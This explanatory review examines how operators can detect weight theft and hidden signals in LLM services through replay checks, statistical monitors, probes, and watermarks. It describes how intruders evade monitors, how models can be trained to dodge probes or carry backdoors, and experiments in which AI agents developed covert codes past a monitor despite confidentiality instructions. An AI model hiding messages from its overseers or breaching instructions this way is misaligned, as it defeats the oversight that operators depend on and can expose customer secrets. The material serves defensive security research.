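| Dangerous | Fails | Below the top 8 | About 16 bits, as for a free choice from the whole vocabulary |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this check limited the leak to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, a slowdown of at least 200 times. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, an intruder who could use all of it would need about a day to steal a one-terabyte model without the check, and more than 200 days with it. Rinberg and colleagues argue that such a delay gives security staff time to intervene, and that a model stolen over months or years may be obsolete by the time the theft is complete.

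The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but as 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in the list of contributions. Only the smaller figure fits the paper's accounting. A false positive is an honest token classed as dangerous, and each one counts as leaking the full 16 bits. If 1% of tokens were classed as dangerous, they alone would bring the leak to 1% of the maximum, twice the reported limit.

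Even at a rate of 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one false alarm if false alarms occur independently. A service that produced a billion tokens a day would get 100,000 of them. Rinberg and colleagues leave each operator to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens, and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that their rule raises an alarm on nearly every honest stream.

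The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a maximum of about 16 bits per token, which only a sender of gibberish could reach. A careful sender was already limited to the entropy of ordinary text. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, honest responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 0.4 bits of entropy per token. The replay check's limit of 0.5% of the maximum is about 0.08 bits per token, so it lowers a careful sender's ceiling only about fivefold. For text with 1.5 bits of entropy per token, the reduction would be about 19-fold if the limit stayed the same. These comparisons are rough because the two papers used different prompts, and the real leak may be well below the limit.

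*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that attackers who write their own prompts can double the possible leak, which reduces the slowdown to about 100-fold. Prompt length alone seems to matter less. When Rinberg and colleagues tried prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, the check became only slightly weaker.

A short secret could still leak quickly. At 0.08 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into 3,200 tokens, which would require seven responses of 500 tokens each.

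Operators could further limit hidden signals by removing the server's free choice between nearly tied tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server pick among them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. An intruder who picked a different token would then break a rule that the auditor can check.

### What the auditor has to trust

These limits hold only if the intruder controls nothing but the server that runs the model. Rinberg and colleagues describe what else must be secure, and some of these requirements are easier to meet than others.

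The verification server has to be trustworthy, because an intruder who controlled it could approve any response. Its simple code and isolation make it harder to break into, and an operator could have independent teams run several such servers. If the operator can't afford a separate system, Rinberg and colleagues suggest using a copy of the software from before the break-in. That requires knowing when the break-in happened, and Juniper shipped its altered code for more than three years before noticing. The verification server also holds the model's weights, so an intruder could steal them from there too. But it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so the operator can severely restrict its outgoing traffic.

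The log has to be complete and accurate, because an intruder could otherwise send one response to the customer and record another. Rinberg and colleagues propose cryptographic fingerprints that would expose any later change to an entry. The fingerprints can't show that the entry was accurate when it was recorded, so the operator needs to record each response as it leaves the data centre, on a machine the intruder doesn't control. A log of every conversation is also a privacy risk. To limit this, the operator could count suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly and look more closely only at users who exceed a threshold.

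An intruder who can predict which responses the auditor will check could hide messages in the others, so the checks must be unpredictable. Random checks work well against a theft spread over many responses. If 1% of responses carry stolen data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But an intruder willing to ignore the warden's limits could fit an encryption key into a single response, and an auditor who replays 1% of responses would miss it 99% of the time. To protect small secrets, the operator would have to check every response, preferably before sending it.

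There must also be no side channels, such as messages in the delays between tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that operators close them by sending responses at a steady pace and making their lengths more uniform. Both measures are possible, though a steady pace would slow some replies.

The paper's threat model lets the outside attacker choose the seeds, which contradicts its appendix on trust, where no attacker may choose or influence them. The stricter rule is safer because a replay can't reveal that somebody chose the seed. A replay would also miss a signal that comes from the model's own weights.

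Both teams tested only ordinary sampling from one model. Many services use *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. To replay this, the auditor would also need the small model and, in some versions, a record of how the service chose each token. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which could leave more room for hidden messages. Differences between programs can also break a replay. Ollama skips the random draw when trimming leaves only one candidate, so an auditor whose program still makes that draw will use the wrong random numbers from then on.

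For now, replaying a response requires a copy of the model's weights. A provider can check its own servers, and anyone can check an open model if the service cooperates over the seed. Customers of a closed model would have to rely on the provider or on an auditor the provider gives access to. A mathematical proof that the server ran the right calculation could remove some of this need for trust, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model.

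## Experiments on catching a slow leak across many responses

An intruder can send so few wrong tokens in each response that numerical noise would explain them. But over hundreds of responses, the excess may add up to strong evidence. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a *square root law* for hidden data that slightly disturbs the statistics of the messages carrying it. To avoid near-certain detection, the sender can increase the total hidden data only in proportion to the square root of the number of messages. Sending 100 times as many messages allows only ten times as much hidden data, or a tenth as much per message.

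An auditor benefits from this only by combining evidence from many responses. Rinberg and colleagues did not settle how to combine it, because an intruder could spread a leak over one user's responses, the first tokens of many users' responses, or all the output from one chip.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The simplest approach is to test each response and raise an alarm at the first failure. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 independent honest responses is

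> 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

and it keeps rising towards 100%.

Applying an ordinary significance test to the accumulated evidence after every response produces too many false alarms. Such a test limits false alarms for one look at the data, but an auditor of a live service has to keep looking. Experimenters who keep collecting data until the result looks significant will eventually succeed, even if there is nothing to find, which Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the discussion of this mistake back to 1940, when Feller noticed it in research on extra-sensory perception.

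Their remedy treats evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the server is honest, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the server is honest, the chance of ever reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the gambler plays. This limit holds because fair bets don't raise the total that a group of gamblers holds on average. If 1,000 such gamblers each stopped on reaching $200, and more than five reached it on average, they would together hold more than the $1,000 they started with.

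An auditor can therefore check the winnings after every response without increasing the risk of a false alarm. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses the same type of test to look for watermarks.

### How the monitor builds up evidence

In October 2026, Ines Ortega-Fernandez, Mateusz Kowalczyk and Keri Warr applied this idea to replay checks in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Warr had also worked on both 2025 replay papers.

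Their monitor replays each response with its seed and looks for mismatches. For each mismatch, it records the *margin*, the gap between the winning token's total and the runner-up's on the trusted copy. Numerical noise rarely causes a mismatch when the margin is wide. In tests on four models, roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched where margins were narrowest, and fewer than 0.1% where they were widest.

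The margin matters because mismatches alone are too common in honest traffic:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest responses with at least one mismatch | Average mismatches per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 4.6 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 5.5 |

The monitor therefore runs seven yes-or-no checks on each response. One checks for any mismatch. The other six each check for a mismatch with a margin above a different threshold, the highest of which is a little over 2. Each check gives only one result per response, so the method still works if mismatches cluster within a response.

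The auditor next has to find out how often honest responses produce each answer. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 honest responses to set the thresholds and another 125 to measure the rates. A measured rate could be too low by luck, so the monitor uses a cautious upper limit, q. For an event that never occurs in n honest responses, the limit is the solution of

> (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.005 / 7

With 125 responses, q is 5.6%, so the monitor allows for honest responses showing the event 5.6% of the time, even though the trusted server never produced it. The probability that all seven limits are high enough is at least 99.5%.

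Once monitoring begins, the evidence for each event starts at 1. After every response, the monitor multiplies it by

> 1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the stake. Suppose q is 0.1 and the stake is 2. A response with the event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and a clean response multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If honest responses show the event exactly 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. Five events in a row raise the evidence to 172, and a sixth takes it to 482, well past 200.

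A real leak would rarely produce an unbroken run like this. If 28% of responses showed the event, the evidence would typically grow by about 14% per response and pass 200 after about 42 responses. The monitor chooses its stake using only the earlier responses. It would choose a stake of 2 if it estimated the rate at 28%, and it stakes nothing if the estimate is at or below q.

The alarm goes off when the average of the seven evidence values reaches 200. If only one of the values grows, it has to reach about 1,400, which in this example takes eight events in a row instead of six. In return, the auditor doesn't have to guess which margins a leak will affect. The betting adds at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the calibration adds another 0.5%, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

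### What the monitor caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor with prompts from real conversations and responses of up to 512 tokens. For each model, they collected 250 honest responses and, for each type of simulated leak, 250 responses to the same prompts. They drew 1,000 random streams of 250 responses from each set, with repeats allowed, and recorded when the alarm went off.

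Some leaks came from a simulated intruder who didn't know the seed. This intruder couldn't tell which token the replay would expect, so some of the mismatches had wide margins. An intruder with the seed could keep the mismatches to near ties, where honest ones are common. The table shows the share of leaking streams that the monitor caught, with the leak rate in bits per token:

| Model | Without the seed | With the seed, lowest rate | With the seed, middle rate | With the seed, highest rate |
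|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100%, after a median of 6 responses | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100%, after 9 | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100%, after 10 | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100%, after 14 | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor raised no false alarms. On honest responses in their original order, the evidence never rose above about 1.2. However, the 1,000 honest streams for each model are reshuffled versions of the same 250 responses, so they are a much weaker test of the 1% limit than 1,000 separate runs would be.

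Leaks made without the seed were easier to catch partly because they were faster. They ran at 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, at least twice the highest rate for leaks made with the seed, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference in detectability comes from the seed. An intruder who controls the whole server would probably have the seed, unless a separate machine makes the random draw.

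When the intruder had the seed, detection depended heavily on the model. The monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, typically after 85 responses, but never caught a faster leak of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Honest responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE-1B-7B contained more mismatches with wide margins, which raised the calibrated limits and allowed more leakage to go undetected.

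These two noisier models use a mixture-of-experts architecture and the other two do not, which may well explain the extra noise. But the four models also differ in family, size and the software that runs them, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues present the explanation only as a hypothesis.

The simulated leaks also relied on the service returning the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Anthropic's interface doesn't return these, and Google has marked the option as deprecated for Gemini 3 models. Withholding the probabilities would stop these particular leaks but not every possible one.

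### Comparison with an alarm on single tokens

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared their monitor with the earlier classifier, which labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous. For the comparison, the classifier raised an alarm at the first token it labeled dangerous. In the test without the seed, this alarm was wrong on every stream, going off on all the honest ones and none of the leaking ones.

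The classifier's rank rule explains this result. Under that rule, the classifier never labels a high-ranking token dangerous. The leaking responses contained only high-ranking tokens, so their many mismatches were labelled suspicious at worst. Honest sampling sometimes picks a low-ranking token, and numerical noise occasionally makes one a dangerous mismatch. The 250 honest responses contained between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, depending on the model, so the 0.01% per-token rate Rinberg and colleagues reported would produce about 5 to 11 false alarms.

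When the intruder had the seed, the single-token alarm was no more useful, because it went off on nearly all streams, both leaking and honest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, which Rinberg and colleagues designed to limit how much information could leak. They never proposed raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, and an alarm that counted suspicious tokens might have done better.

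### What the guarantee depends on

The 1% limit holds only if honest responses keep triggering the seven events no more often than the calibration allowed, so the prompts, model, hardware and software all have to stay much the same. This is hard to ensure, given how much the chip and software affected Qwen3-30B-A3B's match rate in the replays by Karvonen and colleagues.

An operator might calibrate the monitor on one type of chip and then move traffic to a noisier one. If this raised the honest rate of an event from 10% to 28%, the evidence for that event would pass 200 after about 42 responses, even with no intruder. Calibrating on the noisiest setup would prevent this but make leaks harder to detect. A change in what customers ask, or an accomplice sending unusual prompts, could also make the calibration inaccurate.

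The experiments probably understate this difficulty. The test server handled one request at a time, so its responses lacked the noise that comes with a varying load. The monitor also has to be calibrated while the server is not leaking, because it would otherwise treat the existing leak as normal.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed leaks. If a leak triggers an event in 5% of responses and the calibrated limit is 5.6%, the evidence for that event will never build up, however long the monitor runs. More calibration data would lower the limit, to about 0.6% for an event that never occurs in 1,250 honest responses.

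All the simulated leaks began with the first response, but a real intruder might arrive after months of honest operation. A long honest period would delay detection, because the monitor estimates each event's rate from all earlier responses. Suppose the limit is 10%, and 5% of the first 1,000 responses show the event. If a leak then raises the rate to 28%, the estimate will pass 10% only after about 280 more responses, and the monitor will stake nothing on that event until then.

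Restarting the test regularly would reduce this delay, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues cite a general method for detecting changes this way. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that operators should use such alarms more widely, for example to detect abrupt changes in a model's safety or in how often it refuses requests.

Operators would also have to decide which responses belong to one stream. If they ran a separate monitor for each of 1,000 machines and the calibration was sound, they could expect up to five false alarms, because each monitor has a 0.5% chance of one. Raising the threshold from 200 to 200,000 would reduce the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 monitors to 0.5%. Because the evidence grows by multiplication, a steady leak would take only about 2.3 times as long to reach the higher threshold.

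### Bulk theft and small secrets

Slow leaks matter much less for a model's weights than for a short secret. A one-terabyte file of weights contains 8 trillion bits, and an encryption key may contain only 256:

> 8,000,000,000,000 / 256 ≈ 31 billion

At any given leak rate, stealing the weights takes about 31 billion times as long as stealing the key. A leak that needed 200 days of a service's entire output to steal the weights would need about half a millisecond of that output to steal the key.

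Many defences against the theft of weights rely on the weights being large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. It suggests compressing ordinary text before it leaves, so that operators can set stricter limits without cutting off customers. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic when it released Claude Opus 4, and expects eventually to make them low enough that getting the weights out before being detected would be very difficult. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that thieves could also compress the weights, by a factor of 16 to 100, which would shorten the theft accordingly.

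None of this protects a 256-bit key, and the monitor may not either. The leak of 0.030 bits per token that it missed could carry about 2,100 bits in 250 responses of average length, enough for eight keys. Even some of the leaks that it always caught may have carried a whole key before the alarm. If the leaking responses were as long as the honest ones, the leaks made without the seed could have carried about 130 bits from Llama-3.2-3B before a typical alarm, and between about 470 and 740 bits from each of the other three models. These figures are estimates of capacity, since Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues didn't measure how much data got through.

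For a short secret, an alarm is therefore mainly useful as a warning that the secret may already have leaked. The operator can then replace a stolen key, which makes the old one useless, but cannot undo the leak of a customer's private conversation. Keeping such secrets off the model server is safer where possible, but the server has to read customers' prompts to answer them.

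## Experiments on signals that come from the model itself

A replay check can't detect a change made to the model before the auditor took the trusted copy. Suppose the text so far is "The sky was", and an attacker has trained the model to raise the probability of "blue" from 1/4 to 9/10 whenever the prompt contains a certain password. With the password present, the model will usually choose "blue". The trusted copy has the same alteration, so it chooses "blue" too, and the auditor sees a perfect match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantees, and the monitor for slow leaks would also miss it.

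Organisations that run downloaded models are especially exposed to this. A bank might run an openly available model on its own isolated servers to keep private data in-house. But if somebody had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to hide secrets from its prompts in its answers, anyone with the key could read those secrets in any answers the bank published. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) tested how an auditor might discover such a leak.

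### What output statistics missed

The researchers fine-tuned three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt. In tests with secrets that were not in the training data, the models leaked the whole secret 9% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and the training.

The researchers then measured the text as an auditor might. Most of the models wrote about as coherently as before. The original model assigned their text lower probability, and their next-token probabilities had shifted, but both changes were within the range that heavy fine-tuning normally causes. People fine-tune models to change their behaviour, so a shift in the probabilities is not evidence of a leak.

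Westphal and colleagues also argue that much faster leaks could escape notice. They measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

> D = Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is a token's original probability and qᵢ its new one. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, raising the second to the level of the first costs only 0.038 bits. From this they conclude that a leak of 10 bits per token could pass for ordinary fine-tuning. But 10 bits require a choice among 1,024 tokens, which can't all have a probability of 0.3. If one token has a probability of 1/2 and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the same formula gives about 0.9 bits, or 24 times as much. The experiments themselves hid only one bit per token, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

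The leak could sometimes be detected with ordinary benchmarks. Models trained only to leak lost between 9 and 33 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. When the training also included ordinary tasks, models in which the researchers trained only a small set of added weights lost between 3 and 7 points, a drop small enough that it could have many innocent causes.

### What probes found inside the models

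As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple statistical model that predicts something from these numbers. The auditor puts known secrets into prompts, records the activations while the model answers, and trains the probe to recover the secrets. The activations of any model that has read a secret will contain some trace of it, so the auditor does the same with the original model and compares the results.

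Westphal and colleagues tried this with 1,000 secrets and prompts unlike those used in training. The main results are for the two smaller models. An auditor who already knew how the leak worked could use the probe to predict each hidden bit. At the final layer, the predictions were right 95% to 100% of the time for most of the leaking models, compared with about 60% for the original models.

An auditor would rarely know that much, so the researchers also tested a probe that needed only the secrets. It predicted a list of numbers representing each secret, and they scored its predictions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For one Llama model, the score rose from 0.18 before fine-tuning to 0.51 afterwards.

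There were exceptions. One way of hiding the secret often defeated the bit-by-bit probe, and neither probe gave clear results for Ministral-8B when the researchers retrained all its weights. The retrained model wrote noticeably worse text, though, so an auditor would have had another reason to be suspicious.

The bit-by-bit probe was still at least 96% accurate in 15 of 16 cases when the training included ordinary tasks as well as leaking. In another test, the researchers scrambled the hidden message so that nobody could recover it from the text. The similarity score still rose for every model except the fully retrained Ministral, but the bit-by-bit probe worked in only three of eight cases. An auditor can therefore use a probe to detect that a model is processing secrets in an unusual way, even without being able to read what it sends.

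These comparisons are with the original models, so they don't establish how often the method would wrongly flag a model with no hidden signal. A model fine-tuned to handle account numbers for a legitimate purpose might also contain a clearer trace of them.

An attacker can also train a model to avoid probes. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, did this with five open models, which still leaked the whole secret 58% to 79% of the time. Neither of two types of probe flagged any of them. All five became detectable again when the auditor used prompts that followed a single sentence pattern, but the researchers had not trained the models to withstand those prompts.

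### Backdoors that survive an inspection of the weights

Some backdoors can defeat every practical test, including tests that use the model's weights. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for certain types of classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and rejections. Their backdoor lets someone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input.

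How much they could prove depends on the auditor's access. If the auditor can only submit inputs and look at the answers, a saboteur can plant an undetectable backdoor in any type of model. If the auditor also has the weights and the training data, their main proof covers a method called *random Fourier features*. It calculates

> answer = sign of Σⱼ wⱼ × cos(2π(gⱼ · x + bⱼ))

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. Each gⱼ is a list of random numbers and each bⱼ is a random offset, all drawn before training begins. Training sets only the weights wⱼ.

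The saboteur tampers only with the random numbers in gⱼ. The altered numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve, but adding the secret key to x shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a cycle. This flips the sign of every term in the sum, and therefore of the answer. For example, a half-cycle shift turns cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 into cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81.

To detect this, an auditor would have to distinguish the tampered numbers from untampered ones. That is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are impractical to solve even with quantum computers. As with a backdoored random number generator, inspecting the numbers doesn't help, so the auditor needs to know how they were chosen.

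In September 2026, researchers from Old Dominion University and a laboratory of the US National Security Agency built this backdoor with free, general-purpose Python software (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). They used a small classifier with 64 input numbers and 1,200 random features. The backdoored version was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean version. The real key changed 87% of its answers, and a random key changed 49%, about what chance would give. After the team adjusted one setting, the real key changed more than 99%.

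Six statistical tests found no significant difference between the backdoored classifier and a clean one. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues also compared two clean classifiers, and again found no significant difference. Since that is the correct result for two clean classifiers, it shows that the tests don't raise many false alarms, but it doesn't show whether they could detect a backdoor.

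The experiment also didn't test the lattice problem that the proof relies on. Collins and colleagues chose small sizes for convenience, with at most 128 input numbers, and warn that the problem may not be hard at that scale. They also point out that repeated use of the backdoor adds the same key to many inputs, and an auditor with a log of those inputs might notice the pattern.

### Backdoors planted through training examples

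A saboteur who can't tamper with the random numbers might poison the training data instead, adding examples in which a secret trigger leads to bad behaviour. If the trigger is a single word, the defender can block it. With a more complicated rule, the saboteur can keep making new triggers, so the defender has to work out the rule.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a saboteur can't use labelled examples to teach a model a rule that is impossibly hard for a defender to learn. The training procedure takes labelled examples and produces a model that applies the rule to new inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure.

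The proof depends on several conditions:

- **The rule affects training only through the labels.** The saboteur can't use it to choose the random numbers, edit the weights or craft special training inputs.
- **The model applies the rule by itself.** It doesn't consult an outside service.
- **The defender has full access.** This includes the weights, everything the model receives as input, and the training procedure.
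- **The defender has representative examples.** They must include inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that don't, with the right labels.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, since a defender may not know any triggers. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find one, or to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training each attacker and defender on the same number of examples. With a simple secret rule and 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models applied the rule correctly on 86–94% of new inputs, and the defender's models on 85–93%. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both sides scored about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

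Kaneko also tried getting the examples from an existing tool that searches a model for triggers. In this test, a trigger had to contain several particular strings of text at once. The tool's examples were good enough for rules with up to eight strings, though the defender often needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

### Why the proofs and the probe results can both be true

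The two proofs cover different ways of tampering with a model, so both can be correct. Goldwasser and her co-authors let the saboteur choose the random numbers used in training, while Kaneko's theorem assumes the saboteur cannot. An auditor therefore needs to know which parts of training a saboteur could have accessed.

The leaking language models learned their behaviour from training examples. Kaneko's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, because it concerns yes-or-no triggers and excludes training text crafted to fit a secret key. Still, a similar argument may help explain why probes worked. Fine-tuning can only teach a model a connection it can learn, and an auditor can make labelled examples for a probe by putting known secrets into prompts.

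The proof of undetectability establishes that some backdoors defeat every efficient test, whereas the probe experiments show only that a few specific tests caught some specific leaks. The models trained to avoid probes show how limited that evidence is.

The probes also had an advantage because the models leaked any secret the auditor supplied. If a model leaked only after a secret trigger, the auditor would record only normal behaviour. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their backdoor is designed so that even an auditor who can see all the weights can't trigger it. Restricting who can edit the weights and recording every change would help against such a backdoor, while inspecting the finished model might not.

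### Signals that nobody planted

A model could start passing hidden information even if nobody trained it to. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which two models benefit from sharing a secret.

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a security company working with a customer. One AI agent knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this confidential. It wrote short summaries of a public report for a second agent, which chose a connection to block. A monitor checked each summary for coded messages. After every round, both agents learned whether the second had blocked the right connection, and the first also saw which one the second had chosen. The researchers did not give the agents a code for hidden messages or change their weights.

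After 60 rounds, the results depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol was the reader and the monitor in every case:

| Model writing the summaries | Correct connection blocked | Summaries the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

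Guessing would give a score of 25%. Sonnet scored below that because rejected summaries counted as failures. When the reader had no memory of earlier rounds, Sol scored 26.2%, only slightly better than guessing. The monitor also lacked that memory, which helps explain why it approved Sol's summaries.

A replay check would not have caught this, because the secret was part of the writer's input and a trusted copy with the same input and seed would choose the same words. Comparing the model with an earlier version would not help either, because the weights never changed. An auditor with access to both agents could instead swap the messages. When the researchers gave the reader a summary written for a different connection, the reader blocked that other connection in all 160 tests.

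Rewording the summaries disrupted a code that a pair had already developed. But when another model reworded every message from the first round onward, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate.

The leak was slow because a choice among four connections carries at most two bits. A 256-bit key would take at least 128 messages. The agents had a strong incentive to find a code, since they succeeded only if the secret got through. The experiment shows that capable models can develop a code when this helps with their task, even against instructions, but not that they would do so without such an incentive.

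Training can create a similar incentive. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) cites earlier work in which models began to hide messages while training against a monitor. Its experiments compare this with hidden reasoning, in which a model works through a problem inside text that seems to be about something else. In one test, a model learned to hide values it was given almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it had to calculate the values as it went, it was only 69% accurate after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

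GPT-5.5 was able to do hidden reasoning under favourable conditions. On a packing puzzle whose answers left many arbitrary choices, it solved the hidden problem 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing out any steps. None of the other eight models tested could do this. Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model.

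That absence is only weak evidence. *NEST* (2026) reviews tests in which researchers reworded a model's written reasoning, expecting this to destroy anything hidden in the exact wording. The researchers found no sign of hidden reasoning in a model with 175 billion parameters or in Claude 3.7. But those models are now old, and the researchers were looking for reasoning that a model hides for its own use, so they could have missed a message meant for someone else. *NEST* also cites a 2025 report of AI systems attempting hidden communication in the real world.

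Unusual language is not necessarily a hidden signal. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI lab Emergence found that agents developed shared slang without being told to. An auditor may not understand such slang but can see that it is there.

### Subliminal learning

In a 2025 paper, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes on traits to another through training data that seems to have nothing to do with those traits. Despite the similar name, it differs from Simmons's subliminal channel, where a sender chooses a message and a receiver decodes it. Subliminal learning needs neither step, and its effect appears only after the second model has trained on the first one's output.

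The first model can therefore pass on a trait even if nobody has tampered with the random numbers it uses for sampling. Its text would pass a replay check, so an auditor would have to look for the trait in the second model.

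## What has been observed in live AI services

Most of the experiments so far ran on machines that the researchers controlled. Outsiders know much less about what happens inside commercial services. Watermarking is one type of keyed signal that is publicly known to be in use, because the company that builds it into its sampling announced it.

### Undetectable watermarks in theory

Early watermarks for language models noticeably changed the model's probabilities, which could make the text worse. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proved that a provider can mark its text without any detectable change if one-way functions exist. Hopper and colleagues needed the same assumption for hidden messages in general.

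In one formal definition of an undetectable watermark, a tester has access to the original model and to a black box containing either the same model or a watermarked version. The tester can send any prompts and choose each one based on earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester without the key can tell which version the box contains more than negligibly better than by guessing. Such a watermark can't noticeably reduce quality, because a tester could use the drop to identify the watermarked version.

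The key holder has to be able to recognise the text, which is possible only if the response involved enough randomness. Christ and colleagues measure this by *empirical entropy*:

> empirical entropy = −log₂ (probability that the model gives exactly this response)

Ordinary entropy is the average of this quantity over all the responses the model might give, so a particular response can have much less than the average. For example, if a model answers "yes" half the time and otherwise writes one of a million different poems, its entropy is high, but "yes" has only 1 bit, which is too little to carry a reliable mark.

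If a prompt has only one possible answer, that answer can't carry a watermark, because any change would reveal it. The watermarking software has access to the model's probabilities, so it can leave such answers unchanged. The watermark therefore stays undetectable on every prompt, whereas the earlier theorem on hidden messages required a sufficiently unpredictable channel.

According to the main theorem, the key holder will almost certainly recognise a response whose empirical entropy is at least on the order of

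> λ × √L

where λ is the security parameter and L is the length of the response in bits, at about 17 bits per token for GPT-4's vocabulary. A 500-token response is then 8,500 bits long. If λ is 128 and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the response needs about 11,800 bits of empirical entropy, but at 1.5 bits per token it has only 750. It would have to be about 124,000 tokens long to have enough.

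The theorem therefore proves that undetectable watermarks are possible, but it doesn't provide a practical one. Later designs need much less entropy, but they still don't fully combine practicality with a proof of undetectability. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme, tested on two open models, and a separate theoretical scheme with the formal guarantee.

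### Google's SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text was the first watermark in a major live service. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains that it changes only the sampling step. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and chooses among them using scores that depend on a secret key and the preceding few tokens. Someone with the key can later check, without the model, whether a text scores higher than chance would produce. Detection is harder when the text is short or the model had little choice of words.

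Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several grades of "non-distortion". Under the weakest, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over the seeds. A stronger grade preserves the probability of a whole response, and the strongest preserves that of a series of responses. Their experiments used the single-response grade, which somewhat reduces variety between responses. Stronger guarantees can make the watermark harder for Google itself to detect and require more computation.

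Google tried the watermark on live traffic, comparing users' feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without it. It found no loss of quality and went on to use the watermark in Gemini and Gemini Advanced. This is good evidence that a company can put a keyed signal into sampling on a huge scale without making its users less satisfied. The test doesn't show that the signal is undetectable, because the users were rating answers, not looking for a watermark.

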